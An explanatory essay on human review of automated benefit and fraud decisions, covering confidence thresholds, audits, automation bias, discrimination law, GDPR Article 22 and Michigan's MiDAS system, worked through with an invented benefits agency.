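How much escalation protects a claimant depends on what the human reviewer is supposed to contribute. It seems to offer better protection than an appeal, which happens only after the payment has stopped and only if the claimant asks, because escalation brings in a reviewer beforehand without anyone having to ask.

### Four reasons for involving a person

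The usual reason for referring a case to a human is accuracy. A caseworker may correctly decide a doubtful claim that the software would get wrong. She can also find out things that aren't in the data, by phoning an employer or reading a contract that the software has no field for. She may have discretion to depart from a rule when it would produce a harsh result. And she can answer for the decision, by explaining it to the claimant or a tribunal and taking the consequences if she was careless.

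A confidence threshold helps accuracy by selecting the claims on which the model's confidence is lowest, where a competent caseworker has the best chance of correcting it. It does little for the other purposes of escalation.

For example, a model's confidence can be high even when facts are missing. The claimant with the unseen contract scored 0.95 because everything in her file supported the same decision. Conflicting records tend to lower a model's confidence, but an unrecorded fact has no effect on it.

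A confidence threshold is even less suited to finding cases that call for discretion. Suppose the Benefits Act lets the agency overlook an overclaim caused by a bereavement, and a widow forgets to report her late husband's last pay packet. She has broken the rule, so the software gives her case a score of 0.99 and stops her payment. A good model will be more confident the more clearly a rule applies, so people with a strong case for leniency may be among the least likely to have an official read their files. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) describes front-line officials as caught between following fixed rules to treat everyone equally and responding to each person's circumstances. Discretion lets officials respond to those circumstances, but it can also let their prejudices influence decisions.

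Somebody should answer for all 10,000 decisions, including those the software made with high confidence, but that person doesn't need to have read every file. The head of payments can answer for the 200 automatic stops if she knows how the system performs and has the power to change the threshold or switch the software off. Caseworkers' signatures on the escalated claims don't relieve her of that responsibility.

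### The errors that nobody escalates

Caseworkers can improve accuracy only among the claims they see, so if a system escalates only uncertain cases, they can't correct its confident errors. All ten wrongly stopped claimants scored above 0.9, so no caseworker reviewed their files, and better training would not have helped them. If the agency raised its threshold to 0.98, caseworkers would read most of those files, but they still wouldn't see the files of anyone who scored above the new threshold.

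Escalating cases by confidence score also tends to conceal the errors a model makes with high confidence. Suppose the model deteriorates and fifty of the 200 stops are wrong, though the mean score of all 200 is still 0.95. Caseworkers still receive the files scored between 0.5 and 0.9 and decide them well. Those files don't show the errors above 0.9, so the agency's statistics on escalated claims could look excellent.

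The table compares three ways of reaching the ten, with the agency's cost of reading a file set at 0.5. As in the earlier appeals example, the assumption is that all ten ask for a review, along with 40 overclaimers.

| Remedy | Files read | Cost of reading | Wrong stops a faultless reader finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review on request | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| Review of every automatic stop | 200 | 100 | 10 |
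| Random audit of automatic stops | 20 | 10 | 1 on average |

A dozen of the laws and bills that Green surveyed give people a right to request a review after a fully automated decision. Green objects that the harm has already happened by then, that many people lack the means or knowledge to request a review, and that a remedy can be slow.

Reviewing every automatic stop before it takes effect would reach people who would never appeal, but the reader's mistakes would matter a good deal. If she gets one claim in ten wrong, she will leave one of the ten wrong stops in place and let 19 overclaims through. The total loss is then 124 (100 for the reading, 5 for the wrong stop and 19 for the overclaims), compared with 50 if nobody reads the files. On these figures, the agency should review every stop only if a wrong stop counts more than about 13 times as much as a missed overclaim. The only mistakes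 included in this calculation are about entitlement, so it leaves out the benefit of sparing the widow.

A random audit finds few of the wrong stops, but it helps the agency learn how common they are. Checking 20 of the 200 stops finds one wrong stop on average, with about one chance in three of finding none. If fifty stops were wrong, the same audit would find five on average, and would find fewer than two only about 2% of the time. So it would almost certainly reveal a serious fault, though it can't measure a small one precisely. Repeating it for twelve batches would give a sample of 240 files, enough to put an error rate of 5% somewhere between roughly 2% and 8%. To learn about irregular earners as well, the agency would need to draw extra files from that group.

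An agency could sensibly combine an audit with review on request, at a cost of 35, but some people would still get nothing. If only six of the ten appealed, the audit would catch an average of 0.4 of the remaining four.

The agency could also tell all 200 claimants in writing what it had found and wait a week before stopping any payments. Caseworkers would then read only the files of those who replied. The agency would pay 190 overclaims for another week, but the carer could send her sister's letter while she still had an income. Software can send the notices, so a person is needed only when a reply contains something the software can't handle.

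### How reviewers perform

All these remedies depend on readers judging the file for themselves. Green reviewed research on whether people do this and examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that few of the 41 cited evidence that oversight works, and that most of the available evidence suggested it doesn't work reliably.

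One problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to an automated system. People may miss a problem because the system gave no alert, or follow its advice despite contrary evidence. London police officers testing live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

People who overrule an automated recommendation often choose the wrong cases. Green reports that American judges frequently rejected a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

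*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites research published as late as 2025 in which people still relied too heavily on a model's advice, and sometimes did worse with it than the model would have done alone. Explanations can make this worse, because they make people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is right. Displaying the model's confidence may not be enough either, since people find such figures hard to interpret. The paper also cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most decision-makers' overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. A small group outperformed the model, but nobody has a good way of identifying that group beforehand.

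Engineers often assume the reviewer's reliability instead of measuring it. Chatrath and colleagues, for example, assumed that clinicians were 90% reliable. With GPT-5.4, where 39.2% of cases went to review, a true rate of 80% would make the whole process 3.9 percentage points less reliable. If the clinicians always agreed with the machine, the process would be exactly as accurate as the machine alone.

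Caseworkers are especially likely to defer to the system when they review the agency's automatic stops. A caseworker who approved all 200 stops without opening the cases would be right 95% of the time, so her record would look good and she would learn to keep agreeing. To guard against this, the agency can hide the score until she has recorded her own view. It can also mix in old claims whose true answers it knows and check whether she catches the errors.

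Workload probably makes this worse, although the evidence is less direct. Reading 200 files at half an hour each takes 100 hours. If the agency gives one caseworker a 35-hour week to do it, she has about ten minutes per file, and agreeing with the machine is the quickest way to finish. Sargeant and colleagues warn that reviewers under time pressure may misread warnings about a model's uncertainty, and that a warning has less effect if it appears too often.

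The agency also has to judge overrides by the weights it gives to each kind of error. Under those weights, a caseworker should restore a payment whenever the probability of an overclaim is below 0.833 and no further review is available. Suppose she restores 20 payments, each with a 0.75 probability of being an overclaim. Fifteen go to overclaimers, so three-quarters of her overrides look like mistakes. But the weighted loss is 15, whereas stopping all 20 would have wrongly denied five people their payments, for a loss of 25 (5 × 5). A manager who counted only how often she was right would discourage overrides that the agency's own weights favor.

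### Withholding a doubtful score or flagging it

A caseworker reviewing a claim scored 0.75 may decide better if she doesn't see the score, or if she sees it with a warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* compares these options. In *selective abstention*, the software withholds predictions that are too uncertain, and the caseworker decides unaided. In *selective friction*, the software shows her those predictions with a warning about their uncertainty, which is meant to slow her down. In both, she sees sufficiently certain predictions without a warning. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest at a score of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 or 1.

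The paper uses no dataset or experiment, only two hypothetical cases, a lender deciding on a loan and a judge using a prediction of reoffending to decide on a sentence. (An earlier version discussed content moderation instead of sentencing.) With friction, the human may agree or disagree with an uncertain prediction, which may favour the applicant or count against her. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about the applicant whom the model would have accepted but the lender refuses. The lender may know something the model doesn't, but he may also be prejudiced or dislike acting on anything marked as uncertain.

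According to other research, groups with little representation in the training data tend to receive more uncertain predictions, so a single threshold withholds more of their predictions. Suppose 30% of the agency's claims from irregular earners fall in the band for review, compared with 5% of other claims. Irregular earners are a tenth of claimants, but they would account for two-fifths of the reviews (300 of 750). If payments wait for the review, many of the delayed payments would also be theirs.

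Abstention can even reduce a model's accuracy for the group it serves worst. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 irregular earners correctly. Its confidence is high for 50 of the 100, but it classifies only 35 of those correctly, perhaps because it applies a pattern from salaried workers. If it abstains on the other 50, its accuracy for this group falls from 80% to 70%, although its overall accuracy may rise.

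Sargeant and colleagues also consider the Equality Act 2010, the main British law against discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability. They think neither abstention nor friction is likely to count as direct discrimination, because entropy also depends on the quality and quantity of the data and isn't a close enough proxy for any protected characteristic.

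Indirect discrimination is a more serious possibility. It occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that abstention can have this effect by diverting more members of some groups into a slower and less consistent process. The lender would have to show that abstention reduces mistakes and that no less discriminatory measure would be enough. Alternatives include recalibrating the model, setting separate thresholds for different groups, and adding friction. The earlier version of the paper warned that deliberately treating groups differently may itself be direct discrimination, so thresholds set by race or sex would need great care. Friction is easier to defend because everyone stays in the same process, but it too could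 be unlawful if the warnings led to biased refusals.

The legal comparison is convincing within its limits, but it is less certain that friction leads to better decisions. Sargeant and colleagues call this an empirical question, and some of their own evidence counts against the claim. In *Loomis*, the court required written warnings with every COMPAS report, which resembles friction, but Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges more sceptical.

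Their argument about disadvantage also assumes that people are worse off without the machine's help, but at the benefits agency they may be better off. If a claimant is scored 0.85, a caseworker reads her file before her payments can be stopped. If she is scored 0.95, her payments stop before a caseworker reads it. Irregular earners could therefore object more strongly to the automatic stops than to the reviews. The Equality Act would help them only if they overlapped with a protected group, for instance because most of them were women.

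Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality when they carry out their functions. In a 2020 case brought by Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The finding did not require proof that the software was biased. A British benefits agency therefore has a legal reason to audit its system by group.

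### A right to a human decision

Some people want the stronger guarantee that a human makes every serious decision about them. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq examines four arguments for this guarantee. A human decision might be more accurate, might let the person take part and receive reasons, and might be better reasoned or tailored to her as an individual. Machine decisions might also harm society beyond the people they concern. Huq concludes that none of these arguments justifies a general right to a human decision.

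The clearest problem with human review is that it can be less accurate. In 2018, under community pressure, Flint, Michigan, abandoned a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes, and the people who then chose where to dig had a far lower success rate. On the figures used earlier, caseworkers who read every file would wrongly stop 40 payments, compared with the system's ten. It would be odd to give all claimants a right to human review if it led to four times as many wrongly stopped payments.

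Huq also tells a story that seems to support the right to a human decision. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. But that person got involved after the automated check, and Huq argues that claims to a human decision are about when people are involved, since people already take part in designing and using these systems. Taylor needed somebody to look at her case when the result was wrong, which is a narrower demand than having a human make the first decision.

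The narrower right is much easier to defend. A claimant whose contract the software can't read needs someone who can consider it, even if the software makes fewer mistakes overall. The same is true of the widow, and neither of them needs the agency to read the other 198 files.

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that courts could enforce, instead of a right to a human decision. This right would help if the scores predicted ten wrong stops and there were fifty. But the agency's scores are calibrated, so it would not help the ten claimants whose stops were wrong, because the scores predicted that many errors. The right is valuable as a standard for the system, but claimants would still need someone to hear their evidence.

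A badly designed guarantee of human involvement can also harm the human involved. Green argues that oversight policies let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for algorithmic mistakes onto front-line staff. The makers of American risk tools correctly stress that professionals may overrule the scores, but this also means that each wrong decision can be described as the judge's or caseworker's own.

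Suppose the agency makes its caseworker sign all 200 stops in her 35-hour week, and a newspaper finds one of the ten. The agency can show that she signed it, but she didn't choose the model, the threshold or the number of files, and she would have missed her target if she had telephoned anyone. She should take the blame for ignoring a letter that was in front of her, but the head of payments should answer for giving her only about ten minutes per file, and the vendor for a defective model.

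Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, show evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval before it starts. This would quickly expose a reviewer who provides oversight in name only. But the standard is demanding and, as with the 27 questions for developers, caseworkers' own mistakes would continue while the agency gathered its evidence. A trial in which caseworkers read a sample of files without seeing the scores might provide much of that evidence more easily.

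### Article 22 and its reform

European law contains a qualified version of the right that Huq rejects. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

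If the invented agency were in the EU, its 200 automatic stops would clearly fall under the article, because stopping a benefit has legal effects and nobody opens the file. The agency would have to rely on the section of its imaginary Act that allows decisions by computer, and the law would need to include suitable safeguards. The article wouldn't require a caseworker to read any of the 200 files before the payments stopped.

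The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an institution might escape the article by having someone approve whatever the computer produces. European data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, as Green notes. The CJEU narrowed the loophole further in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about them. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant might have no effective protection, since the lender often wouldn't know how the score was produced and the credit agency would have no duty to explain it.

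The ruling matters for any vendor whose scores a benefits office follows almost automatically. The court did not specify how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. An office that could show how often caseworkers departed from the score, and why, would be in a better position than one that could show only their signatures on the decisions.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but changed this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. As Sargeant and colleagues explain, the new Articles 22A to 22D allow solely automated decisions by default, with stricter rules for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Many disability claims presumably fall under those stricter rules. For other significant decisions, the institution must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

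These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that ministers can define further. Sargeant and colleagues point out that this gives institutions a reason to put a person in the process to avoid the safeguards. A claimant whose file a hurried caseworker approved could have fewer rights than one whose file the software handled alone. The researchers recommend that institutions record each review, including the reviewer's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the machine.

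The EU has considered loosening its own rule. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The proposal would make clear that a company may automate a decision it needs for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents the member states, then discussed a compromise draft dated 20 February (Council of the EU, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026). According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. Parliament was still working on the personal-data proposals on 1 April (Lewis Silkin, *The latest on the Digital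 Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so Article 22 had not changed by then. These proposals are separate from the AI Omnibus, which postponed parts of the AI Act.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made fraud decisions both with and without staff, which allows an unusually direct comparison. From October 2013 to August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, identified suspected fraud and assessed penalties. The computer alone decided some cases, while others went on to an investigator. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports a later review of 62,784 cases that people had not appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had handled.

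The often-quoted higher figure of 93% comes from the first stage of the review, which covered about 22,000 computer-only cases according to the Associated Press (2017).

Cases with staff involvement were reversed about half as often. Staff involvement may not have caused the whole difference, because cases did not go to investigators at random and the two groups may have differed from the start. A 44% reversal rate is still terrible for a process that included a person.

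The reasons for the reversals help to explain it. Partway through the review of the cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 72% of the reversals involved wages averaged over a whole quarter, a practice the United States Department of Labor later disallowed. Robodebt similarly averaged income over a year. Adding a person doesn't correct a bad rule if that person applies the same rule. In another 15%, staff had reached the claimant and obtained new information. The invented agency could gain such information by writing to claimants first.

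Most of the people whose cases were reversed had in fact been overpaid, but had not intended to cheat. A system that compares wage records may detect overpayments reliably without having any evidence of intent, so these cases depended largely on facts outside the data. Accusing someone of fraud instead of only asking for the money back had severe consequences, since state law set penalties of 400%.

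Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She divided each payment in half and reported that as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The figures didn't match, and MiDAS labeled the mismatch as fraud without human review. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she didn't learn the details of the claim against her until the end.

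Review on request failed most people. People appealed only 4,955 of the fraud cases from the period, or about 7%. The later review reversed about 70% of the cases that nobody appealed. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports one reason. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they couldn't appeal in time.

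If Article 22 had applied in Michigan, it would have covered the 40,195 computer-only findings. Whether it covered the other 22,589, thousands of which were also wrong, would have depended on how much the investigators had decided themselves. *SCHUFA* might not have helped, since an investigator who independently averaged the wages would have made the same mistake without drawing on the computer's conclusion.

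Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and a federal court agreement later confirmed the change. No comparable error rate is available for the period afterwards. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions, but that figure covers all kinds of cases, and some may have begun before the change. By 2021 staff had to review every accusation of fraud, but a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that people were still calling him every day with similar problems (*Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits*, 2021).

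A random audit could have exposed the failure early. In a sample of 20 computer-only findings, about 17 would have been wrong by the standard of the later review. But the auditors would have had to ask claimants what had happened, because repeating the computer's calculation would only have reproduced its answer.
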